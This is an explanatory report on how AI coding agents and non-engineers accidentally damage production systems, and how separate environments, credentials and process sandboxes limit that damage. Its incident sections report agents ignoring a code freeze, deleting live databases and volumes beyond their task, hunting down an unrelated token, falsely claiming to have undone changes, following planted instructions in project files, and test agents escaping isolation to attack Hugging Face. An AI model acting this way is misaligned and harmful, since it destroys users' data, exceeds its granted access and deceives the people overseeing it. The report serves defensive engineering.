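# Accidental damage to production systems by non-engineers and AI assistants, and how sandboxed development environments prevent it

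## Production systems and the people and programs that can now change them

A production system is the live software and data that users depend on, such as the website where customers book, the database that holds their bookings and the service that charges their cards. Engineers have always damaged such systems by accident, typically by mistaking one thing for another and deleting or overwriting it. Coding agents, which are AI models that run commands, edit files and call services in a loop until they finish a task, now do work that engineers used to do by hand. Non-engineers, such as product managers, designers and founders who change software without training in how to run it, can use these agents to change the same live systems. The usual protection is to have people and agents work on a separate copy of the system, often called a sandbox, where a mistake cannot reach customers.

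### How a change reaches customers

A small booking company might have a production database of 40,000 bookings, which its website reads from and writes to all day. An engineer who wants to change the website works in a separate development environment rather than on the live version. This environment is a working copy of the system with its own data and passwords, so even the worst mistake there takes only an hour to fix by setting up the copy again.

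Once the change works there, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposal that shows line by line what would change in the company's code. A colleague either sends it back or accepts it, which merges the new lines into the shared code. A deployment pipeline, the automated steps that test a change and carry it to production, then installs the new version on staging, a copy of production used for testing. If nothing breaks, the pipeline installs it on production too. The steps vary by company. At epilot, which makes software for energy companies, the pipeline builds a live preview of every pull request so that anyone can try the change before an engineer merges it, according to Kuosmanen's *Our Entire Company Ships Code Now*.

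Code follows this route, but people often change data directly. To delete a booking, someone connects to the database and sends it a command. The booking is gone a moment later, with no pull request or rehearsal, and the login is the only safeguard.

That login is a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. Each credential belongs to a role, a named set of permissions. The booking company might have one role that can only look at bookings and another that can also add, change and delete them. When a command arrives, the database checks that the role permits it. It cannot check whether the sender meant it, or whether the sender was a person or a program. Programs need credentials too. The website has to log in to the database, so the database's address and password usually sit in a settings file next to the code, and copies of that file tend to end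 up on laptops.

### What a coding agent does with a request

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The agent program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools it can use, such as a shell (the text window where people type commands to a computer). The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If it returns a command, the agent program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of commands.

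Anthropic's guide to its agent, Claude Code, gives a harmless example. If a user asks the agent in one short sentence to fix failing tests, it might decide on its own to run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

The agent also has the user's access. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code can run any command the user could run from the command line. If a product manager's laptop holds a password for production, the agent on that laptop effectively has it too. The model chooses each command based on the text it has been given, so it can tell which database is live only if that text identifies it, whether in a file name, a note or a message from the user.

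Most agents can show an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before it runs. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of settings from confirmation of every action to full autonomy, with a trend toward autonomy. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. An agent's closing message also deserves some caution, because the model generates it about its own work. Even without any deception, the message can read "done" when the agent has acted on the wrong thing.

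### Two things called a sandbox

The word has two meanings in this field, and people who mix them up can believe they have a protection that they lack.

In the first sense, a sandbox is a separate development environment. *Sandboxes*, a documentation page from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, defines them as copies of a customer's system used for development, testing and training without affecting production data. Another Salesforce guide calls the same copies staging environments, so even vendors use these terms loosely.

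In the second sense, a sandbox is a set of limits on which files and network addresses a running program can reach. This report calls it a process sandbox. The operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) sets the limits. Anthropic argues that file and network limits are both necessary, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's private keys, and an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

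Separate development environments and process sandboxes prevent different mistakes, because a separate environment changes which system the agent works on, while a sandbox limits what the agent can access from where it runs.

| Mistake | Separate development environment | Process sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes every booking in the database it is supposed to work on | Limits the loss to a copy | No help: the agent needs access to that database |
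| The agent deletes unrelated files on the user's laptop | No help if the environment runs on the same laptop | Stops it, if those files lie outside the limits |
| The agent finds a production password in a file and connects | Stops it only if the environment contains no such password | Stops it if the limits hide the file or block production's address |
| The agent deletes production data through a connected outside service | Stops it only if that connection has no rights over production | Often no help, because the connection may run outside the limits |

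Agents reach outside services through connectors, many of them built on a standard called MCP (Model Context Protocol). Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's comparison of sandboxing options lists file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) as running directly on the user's machine, outside Claude Code's built-in sandbox. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine isolates these too. Even then, if the agent is allowed to contact a remote service, it can do whatever its credential permits there.

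### Who the non-engineers are, and what they ship

The most direct figures come from a survey of 818 US workers that the automation company Zapier commissioned in May 2026. All of them had built or deployed a working tool for their job with AI coding tools in the past year. Gillespie (2026), in *34% of people shipping software using AI tools*, reports that about a third of them had neither taken college programming courses nor worked as a developer. Of that third, 56% build things that customers or the general public will see, and 49% had shipped four or more tools within a year. Thirty percent get from idea to working tool in less than a day. Zapier sells controls for this kind of software, and the untrained group was only about 280 people. Because the survey included only people who had built or deployed a tool, it also doesn't show how common this is among workers in general.

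Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) puts the total at more than 5 million a week, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. But Johnston and colleagues classified people as developers or non-developers by what they mostly asked for, so their non-developers include a lawyer who drafts memos with Codex but exclude a product manager who spends all day changing code. The growth figures therefore show that more people outside engineering are using agents, but not how many of them change software. OpenAI does say that its own non-technical staff regularly take on coding and other technical tasks with Codex, although few workplaces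 resemble OpenAI.

Kuosmanen opened all 219 of epilot's code repositories to product managers, designers, support staff and others, and gave them coding agents. In 60 days the company merged 629 pull requests, 40 of them from 11 non-engineers. Some changes were small, such as the 116 improvements to the German translations that native speakers cleared. Others were full features. One product manager built automatic tagging for uploaded files, which he had specified three months earlier, and a colleague in sales and marketing delivered pivot tables that customers now use. The non-engineer described the problem, the agent wrote the code and an engineer reviewed it. Kuosmanen made that review compulsory only after one non-engineer deployed unreviewed code straight to production, luckily without damage.

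About 6% of the changes came from outside engineering, a modest share at a firm where everybody was encouraging it. This account comes from the person who ran the project. Vendors expect that share to grow. In October 2026 the coding platform Replit began selling a similar arrangement as a product. *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company* (McLachlan, 2026) describes staff who state a change in plain language, watch a live preview and let the agent open the pull request, while engineers decide what ships.

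In *Vibe Coding in Production*, Basgen and Frain (2026) report seven in-house applications in production at Emerson College, including one that manages accounts across more than twenty campus systems. They define vibe coding as running code you have not read, and say they do this within limits and with heavy testing.

### What they tend not to know

People without training seem to know that AI-generated code can be unreliable. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting, divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups rated the quality of AI-generated code about the same and knew that it can look right and be wrong. But around 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, while the only people who said they never check it were non-developers. Non-developers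 were also more likely to give up on fixing a fault because they could not understand the code.

These results are self-reported, and only about 17% of the non-developers used such tools for production work at their job. After the researchers accounted for hours of practice and length of exposure to the tools, a person's group no longer predicted their answers, which suggests that the missing skill is an ordinary one learned through practice. The questions were about code, though, and people can learn less by trial and error on live systems, because a command run against the wrong database usually completes without an error.

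It can be hard to tell which database is live, for example. A staging copy has the same tables and table names as production, and often much the same data, because tests run on it would otherwise be of little use. Engineers tell the two apart by an address or a naming convention that someone explained to them in their first week. Sometimes nobody could have explained the difference, because nobody decided that the database should be a production database. Craycraft (2026), in *When to vibe code an app and when to hire someone*, warns about the prototype that works so well that a colleague starts to depend on it. Its database is then a production database, even if everyone still thinks of it as part of a prototype.

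A product manager who has never opened the settings file has no reason to suspect that it contains a password for the live system, but an AI agent looking for a way to connect will open that file early on.

People who have worked in shared documents expect to be able to undo changes, and coding agents partly meet that expectation. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore it on request. According to Anthropic's guide, this covers only file changes, so it can't undo actions on databases, outside services or deployments. The same conversation can therefore include both reversible and irreversible steps, which look alike on the screen.

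### "Delete the test bookings"

The product manager at the booking company has a demonstration tomorrow and wants to clear the old practice data out of the staging copy. The manager's whole request to the coding agent is "Delete the test bookings."

1. The agent searches the project folder for a database and finds a single address in the settings file, under the name `DATABASE_URL`. It is production's address. An engineer copied the file across when setting up the laptop.
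2. The agent searches the project's notes for "test bookings" and finds a line that the engineers wrote about staging: everything in the test database is test data, clear it before demos.
3. The agent connects to the address it has and runs `DELETE FROM bookings;`. The command names no condition, so it applies to every row.
4. The database checks the role, which may delete bookings, and answers `DELETE 40000`.

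The agent reports that it has deleted the test bookings. The number deleted doesn't look wrong either, because the staging copy also holds about 40,000 bookings.

Each step was a fair guess from what the agent had read. The command was right for staging, but the agent sent it to production. This is a wrong-target action, an operation on an object other than the one the user intended. If the product manager had meant a dozen dummy bookings that staff once entered on the live site, production would have been the right database, but the same command would have been an over-scope action, one broader than the task required. The request fits both meanings, so an engineer would probably have asked which database to use. An agent can ask too, but it may pick one without asking. Ji and colleagues gave agents operational tasks with deliberately vague wording, such as "the old one" where several objects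 fitted, and found that vagueness about the target was the main source of wrong-target actions.

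## Telling an accident from misuse and from an attack

The product manager's loss of 40,000 bookings at the booking company was an accident, meaning harm that the person giving the instruction did not want and that no attacker caused. The database would have responded the same way if an angry employee had sent the command on purpose, or if an outsider had sent it with a stolen password. The employee's deletion would be misuse, which is harm that an authorised person causes on purpose. The outsider's deletion would be an attack, and it would still be an attack if the outsider never touched the database but planted instructions for the company's agent to read.

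An accident, misuse and an attack can do the same damage, but they require different protections. A red banner reading PRODUCTION takes an afternoon to add and will stop some accidents, but it won't stop an attacker, and it confirms that they have found the right database. A company therefore has to decide which of the three it is guarding against before it chooses controls.

### Four sources of harm

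NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US standards agency wrote for federal bodies, sorts the sources of harm to computer systems into four types:

- **Adversarial:** people, groups, companies or states that try to exploit an organisation's dependence on its computers. Insiders count as well as outsiders, so this type includes both misuse and attacks.
- **Accidental:** errors that individuals make in their everyday work, whether they are ordinary users or administrators.
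- **Structural:** equipment, cooling, power supplies or software that fails, for example through age or because it runs out of resources.
- **Environmental:** natural disasters, and failures of outside infrastructure such as the electricity grid.

The same event can have very different causes. NIST gives the example of a server going offline, which could result from a flood of hostile traffic, sabotage by an administrator, an administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power cut.

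NIST rates adversaries on their capability, their intent and how closely they target the organisation. It rates accidents and other non-adversarial threats only on how much of the organisation's systems they would affect. Assessors estimate the likelihood of an attack from what the adversary wants and can do, and the likelihood of an accident mainly from how often similar accidents have happened before.

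Adversaries also adapt, which NIST calls threat shifting. When they notice a safeguard, they may wait, pick a softer target, add resources or change their method. People who make errors do not do this, so a company that removes the cause of nine in ten of its wrong-database errors can expect about a tenth as many next year. Closing nine of the ten ways in for an attacker may not reduce attacks by the same proportion, because the attacker may use the tenth.

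NIST's 2012 scheme predates coding agents and fits them badly. It defines accidents as errors by individuals, and structural failures as things breaking down. The agent that emptied the bookings table was not an individual and had not broken down. The closest match is probably an error by a privileged user, provided that the agent gives up when something stops it, as most people would.

### Least privilege as protection against error

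The classic argument for limiting permissions starts with accidents rather than intruders. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included least privilege among their design principles: each person or program should have only the permissions its task needs. They wrote that this primarily limits the damage from "an accident or error". They added that it makes improper use of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to check when someone suspects misuse.

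In the same paper's example of divided authority, an airline reservation clerk can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but cannot print the full passenger list. At the booking company, a product manager's role could have been limited to reading bookings. The database would then have refused `DELETE FROM bookings;` whether the person running it was careless, spiteful or trying to steal.

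Another principle is to start from no access and grant permissions one by one, rather than start from full access and list exceptions. Errors in the rules are inevitable, but a user who is missing a permission will complain within the hour, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until the damage occurs.

Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished security from features that only prevent mistakes. In many commercial systems of the time, a determined user could get at all the stored information, but there were enough safeguards against error that anyone who got past them had probably done so on purpose. The safeguards were useful, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought it wrong to claim that they provided any security. Warning labels and confirmation boxes are safeguards of this kind.

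### Slips, mistakes and violations

Accidents differ among themselves too. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, classifies errors by what the person intended.

In a slip, the plan is fine but the action goes wrong. For example, an engineer with staging and production open in separate windows types a command meant for staging into the production window. According to Reason, people confuse objects more easily when they look alike, sit close together or do the same job, and all three are true of a staging copy and production.

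In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. For example, an engineer deletes the table `bookings_2019` because they believe nothing uses it any more. The yearly tax report, which reads that table, fails.

Reason treats rule-breaking separately, in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*. A person who commits a violation usually breaks a rule deliberately but does not intend any harm. For example, an engineer may know that every change should go through the deployment pipeline, but edit the production database directly because the pipeline takes forty minutes and customers are waiting, and then mistype a number. Reason points out that breaking a rule may be harmless in itself, but that the errors people make while breaking it can be fatal.

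People often notice a slip within seconds, because they know what should have happened. Reason writes, in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, that mistakes are much harder to detect and can go unnoticed for long periods. The company might not discover that the tax table is missing until eleven months later, after it has discarded the last backup that contained it. Confirmation boxes are also less effective against mistakes than against slips. A box gives an engineer in the wrong window a chance to notice, but an engineer who believes that the table is unused will read the question and click yes.

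Violations need a different remedy. Reason describes British railway shunters, whose rulebook barred them from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some couplings were so short that a shunter could connect them only at the moment the buffers compressed, so the shunters broke the rule, and some died each year. Reason advises making the permitted way quicker and more workable rather than raising the penalties. The same probably applies to software teams. If a fault never appears on staging because the data there is too limited, engineers will look for it in production.

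*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines operational safety for coding agents as the problem of unintended harm during "benign, goal-directed use", which avoids most questions about intention. The paper applies this definition to 547 failures that users of coding tools reported publicly. In one, a developer told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without changing anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then reported that it had undone the change when it had not. It also added a code library without checking that the live service could run it, and production crashed.

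A person who did this would have committed a violation and perhaps lied. It is hard to say whether an agent did, because the model may have lost track of the instruction during a long session. That would be closer to forgetting, for which Al Hasan and Biswas have a separate category. They use the word "deception" for false reports like the one about the configuration file, but only to describe the output, and they make no claim about the model's intent.

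### One command, four actors

The command `DROP TABLE bookings;` deletes the bookings table and everything in it. The events before and after the command depend a good deal on who sends it.

A careless person thinks the window is connected to staging, or does not know that customers depend on the table. If the database refuses the command, most people would stop, recheck the address and perhaps ask a colleague. Someone who did delete the table might be slow to admit it out of embarrassment, but would be unlikely to tamper with the logs.

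An overeager agent might send the command because a developer asked it to fix a failing update, and the quickest fix is to delete and recreate the table. The agent may have read that the database is live, and even that nobody should delete anything there. If the database rejects the command, the agent may well keep trying to finish the task, because the rejection looks like any other error message. It has no motive to hide the deletion, and the command normally stays in the session record. The agent's closing message is less reliable than that record, as the developer with the configuration file found out.

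A malicious employee knows what the table holds and how much damage its loss would do. If one login fails, the employee can try another, wait for a quiet evening or talk a colleague into helping. The employee will also want to cover up the deletion afterwards. The US Department of Justice has described an indictment of two brothers, one of whom allegedly deleted about 96 databases of US government information. One belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, and CyberScoop reports that it was a production database. About a minute after deleting it, according to court documents, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. He allegedly turned to the AI tool only for advice, after he had already chosen the target.

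An outsider can plant instructions in something an agent will read, such as a project's documentation, and the agent may follow them as part of its task without detecting an attack. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and that outsiders can steer them in this way. In a small experiment, an agent built on GPT-5.1 followed instructions planted in project files in nine of ten runs. In a separate task without planted text, it used a more powerful tool than it needed in four of ten runs. The agent ran without defences, and newer models may behave differently.

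If the database rejects the command, this agent may keep trying, as an overeager one would, and the outsider can also rewrite the text and try again. The outsider can tell the agent to leave the deletion out of its report. If the agent uses the user's login, the database's log will show an ordinary command under that user's name.

### Which controls help against which harm

The table below takes seven common controls one at a time and assumes that somebody has set each of them up properly.

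| Control | Accident | Misuse | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Helps people who look at it, and agents only if it appears in text they read | No help | No help |
| Confirmation box | Catches slips, but few mistakes | No help: the employee clicks yes | No help if the attacker answers it |
| Separate credentials for production | The command fails or reaches only a copy | Limits employees to what their own roles allow | Limits a stolen login or hijacked agent to what its role allows |
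| Process sandbox | Keeps an agent away from files and addresses outside its limits | Little help: the employee can work outside it | Limits what a hijacked agent can reach or send out |
| Second approver | Catches errors that the approver recognises | The employee must find an accomplice or fool the approver | The attacker must get past two people |
| Backups | Bring back lost data | The same, if the employee cannot delete them | The same, if the attacker cannot delete them, but no help with stolen data |
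| Audit log | Shows what to repair | Deters the employee and provides evidence, if the employee cannot erase it | Shows what happened, if the attacker cannot erase it |

A confirmation prompt can prevent an accident but not deliberate harm, because the only person who has to approve the command is the one who sent it. Someone who is about to delete the bookings table by mistake learns from the prompt that they are working in production, and can cancel. A malicious employee or a thief with a stolen password wants to delete the table, so they click yes.

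Planted text is a partial exception. The attacker writes the instruction, but the user answers the approval prompt, so a user who reads the command can still stop it. Goel rates human approval highly for sensitive operations, but warns that people who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them. Reason describes a similar error among train drivers, who occasionally see a red signal as green because it has always been green when they reached it.

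Separate credentials help in all three cases because they work regardless of intent. Suppose the login on the product manager's laptop opens only the staging copy, and only the pipeline and two engineers have the production login. A careless `DROP TABLE` from the laptop then deletes only the staging table. An angry marketing employee who wants to delete the production table can't reach it. An outsider who steals the laptop's login, or steers the agent on it, can reach only staging.

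This protection has two gaps. A single production password left in a settings file on a laptop removes it for everyone who uses that laptop, including agents. It also does little to limit the two engineers, who need to be able to change production. For that kind of access, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a lock that needs two keys held by different people, so that one error, one lie or one disloyal person is not enough to open it. In software, this usually means requiring a second approver. But approval takes a colleague's time at every change, and a colleague who shares the engineer's wrong belief about a table will approve its deletion.

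A process sandbox is more useful against agents than against people. Goel finds that it is good at limiting how far damage spreads (the "blast radius") but cannot by itself stop an agent from following planted instructions. Goel also describes agents that run inside a sandbox but can start a deployment pipeline. The pipeline runs outside the sandbox, often with production credentials, so the agent gains indirect access to far more than the sandbox allows.

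Backups and audit logs help only after the damage has happened, and their value depends on who can delete them. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that records of a break-in could replace prevention, because a clever attacker can erase the traces. People who cause damage through carelessness rarely try to erase them, so an ordinary log on the same server is usually enough to reconstruct an accident. To guard against a malicious administrator, the company needs to keep the log and the backups where that administrator cannot alter them. Recovery also depends on how recent the backups are. In the case of the two brothers, The Record cites a Bloomberg report that certain agencies permanently lost every public records request from February 14 to 18. The deletions allegedly began on February 18, so the gap would be consistent with restoring a backup that was several days old.

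### Where the distinction strains

An agent with a harmless goal may look for another way when a control blocks it, so its behavior can be less like carelessness than the word "accident" suggests. In NIST's terms, such an agent has some of an adversary's capability without the intent. Labels, confirmation boxes and written rules are weak controls for agents because they only work if whoever sends the command is willing to stop. Controls that would also stop a person who wanted to get through, such as separate credentials, are safer. Most of the work of setting them up also protects the company against misuse and attacks.

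People can also be persistent without malice. An engineer who bypasses a slow pipeline means no harm, but will probably bypass the next obstacle too if customers are still waiting. Any damage is an accident, because the engineer did not want it. But a company that blames carelessness will add another warning about a rule the engineer already knows.

Some incidents are of more than one kind. An employee, or an agent, might publish a production password by mistake, and an outsider might then use it to delete the bookings. NIST describes harm as generally resulting from a series of events, each exploiting one or more weaknesses, so it makes sense to classify each step rather than the whole incident. In this example, a warning might have prevented the accidental publication, but by the time of the attack, only limits on what the password could do would have helped.

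In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which summarises METR's findings. The agents were trying to get past the test, and neither account describes a person who wanted to harm Hugging Face. But hundreds of agents worked for days against another company's defences, which goes well beyond an accident such as an engineer typing in the wrong window, and Hugging Face had to defend itself as it would against any other attacker.

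## How mistaken changes reach production

Most accidents with live systems happen when a database or cloud service correctly carries out a valid command from a login that has permission to send it. Five incidents reported since July 2025 each show a different way such a command can reach production. A sixth, at a Swedish television producer, shows how quickly people now blame an AI agent for a loss.

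### One database for testing and for customers

Replit users describe the app they want in a chat, an AI agent writes the code, and Replit hosts the finished app. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, was using Replit to build an app that stored business contacts. The version the agent worked on shared a database with the live version, so the agent's mistakes could damage live data.

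Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. According to Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, he wrote the freeze down and told the agent to always ask first. The agent then found what looked like an empty database and tried to repair it without asking. Its command deleted the live records, which covered about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, according to Lemkin's posts on X. The agent needed no extra permission because it had held full rights over the only database since it began building the app. It later told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data.

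Bytebase, which sells database controls and so has an interest in the view, calls a rule in a prompt "a request, not a lock". That description fits what happened. Lemkin's freeze changed nothing at the database. The agent kept the same login and rights, and the freeze was only a sentence in its conversation, one of many influences on what the model did. To enforce the freeze, someone would have had to withdraw the agent's right to change the tables. Because development and production shared a single database, that would also have stopped all work on the next version. Replit separated the development and production databases within days.

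Non-engineers are probably more exposed to this than to anything else described here, because the kind of prototype Craycraft warns about usually starts with a single database.

### A powerful credential within reach

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the company's production data during a routine task in staging.

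1. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that a login it needed did not fit.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
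4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once.

The agent took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database. The action went beyond the task, which required no deletion, and it also hit the wrong target. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the volume belonged only to staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, much weaker than the request itself, because Crane's question already assumed a fault.

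Crane's account puts the incident on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane writes that Railway advertised its connector for AI agents on April 23, "the day before our incident", and describes customers arriving to collect cars on the Saturday after the incident. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* (Baba Aissa, 2026) dates Crane's post to 25 April, which may explain why some published accounts give later dates for the incident.

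They also disagree about recovery, mostly because many of them rely on Crane's first post. Crane wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover anything. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and rental firms had no record of who was coming to pick up a car. Crane spent the Saturday helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April post saying that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer has all its data again. The deletion therefore caused a weekend of disruption and manual work but no permanent data loss. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI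 Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists significant data loss and omits the recovery.

Crane and Railway also disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane says that every token can do everything. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offers tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account. He concedes that the setup screens did not make the choice obvious.

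Those limits restrict where a token works, but Crane wanted to restrict what it could do. If the domains belonged to the production app, a token confined to production could probably still have deleted the production volume. Railway's fourth option, designed for outside apps, allows finer permissions, but few people would think of using it for a small domain script.

### An agent with its operator's role

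In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer went down in one region in mainland China. The service shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

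Engineers at AWS seem to have asked the AI to fix a problem. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that the tools had the same permissions as the people operating them and that no second person had to approve the changes.

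An agent gets a cloud role as easily as a database login, because the service issues a credential when the engineer signs in and any program the engineer starts can use it. Amazon says the role in this case was misconfigured. An engineer can have an excessive permission for years without causing harm, because they don't know about it or would never use it. An agent with the same role may try whatever looks likely to finish the task, so it is more likely to discover the excessive permission.

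Deleting and recreating an environment is a good way to fix a broken development copy, but in production it leaves customers without a service until the new environment is running.

Amazon describes the damage as very small. It affected one service in one of 39 regions but not storage or databases, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. The service came back, and neither side reports lost data.

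### An infrastructure tool with a false picture

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), he describes losing the platform that stored 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of the resources it manages. The command `terraform plan` compares the description with that list and shows what Terraform would change, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` removes everything on the list. If a resource is missing from the list, Terraform treats it as not yet built.

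On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website. The agent advised him to create a separate Terraform project for it, but he added the site to his existing project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

1. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. With an empty list, Terraform planned to build everything again. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls seeing about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six. The agent was running without approval prompts and had begun building before he had taken this in. He stopped it partway.
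2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates it had just created, to leave production alone and to show him the list first.
3. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
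4. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time and proposed `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this sensible and let it go ahead.

The command removed the network, the servers, the database and its automatic snapshots. When Grigorev asked where the database was, the agent told him it had deleted it.

Terraform's list of resources was wrong at first but accurate by the time of the deletion. Grigorev, however, thought it contained duplicates. In Reason's terms, he made a mistake rather than a slip, because the command did what he had agreed to but he was wrong about which resources it would delete. An approval prompt that showed him only `terraform destroy` would not have helped. Terraform normally prints every resource it is about to remove and waits for a typed "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, this command ran with automatic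 approval.

He got everything back, though partly by luck. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS support then found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One recovered table held 1,943,200 rows. He had been preparing to lose the data for the older courses permanently.

### A test command sent to production's address

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (July 2026), an engineer at Prisma, which makes database tools for programmers, discusses a case in which a developer asked an AI agent to change a database's schema, the layout of its tables. After getting a warning, the agent escalated and deleted 87 tables. The project's settings file, `.env`, pointed to the production database. The case is less well documented than the others, and it is unclear how much of the data was recovered.

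Programmers change a database's schema through migrations, small files that each record one change, so that anyone can rebuild the same tables by running the files in order. If someone alters the database directly, it no longer matches the files, which is called drift. For years, the database tool Prisma responded to drift by offering to reset the database, which means dropping the tables and rebuilding them empty. It warned that all data would be lost.

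Erasing the database is the right response on a developer's own copy, because the test data takes seconds to recreate. Whether it is harmless depends entirely on the address in the settings file, which people can miss in the warning unless they read it closely. Production may even be more likely than a test copy to show drift, because engineers make hurried repairs there by hand.

This accident happened the same way as the one at the booking company, but with a broader command. Unlike the agent at PocketOS, this one did not have to search for a credential. It used the address the project had given it, so a separate test database would not have prevented the accident unless the project's file pointed to it.

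Prisma has since stopped offering resets in this situation, and newer versions block an agent's most destructive commands until a person explicitly consents. This helps if the tool detects the agent and the person knows which database the tool is connected to. Prisma considers these measures insufficient and argues for tools in which nobody can start the catastrophic action.

### The missing television season

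On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the whole second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, about five weeks before its premiere. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), which summarised the story, the newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server that held the finished edit. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

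TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no agent had acted independently and that the cause was human. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not rule out AI involvement. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found that a person deleted the season by mistake, with no AI involved.

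So a person gave the instruction themselves, presumably using their ordinary access to the server. The deletion removed the finished edit, which according to Aftonbladet represented hundreds of days of work, and the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff has to edit the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

TV4 had reasons to prefer an explanation that didn't involve AI, since it depends on the producer and acknowledges that most production companies now use AI. But the claim that an agent was involved rests on unnamed sources, and TV4 is the only party known to have investigated. On present evidence, this was an ordinary accident without an AI agent. It did more lasting damage than any agent incident with a known outcome, because it was the only one in which nobody could find a usable copy.

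### The dispute over cause

Amazon attributes the Cost Explorer interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. The best argument for this view is that an engineer who used the same role to delete the same environment would have caused the same interruption. If the role had lacked permission to delete the environment, Kiro's attempt would have failed with an error message. Of the two causes, the role's permissions and the model's judgment, a company can correct only the first, and can do so in an afternoon.

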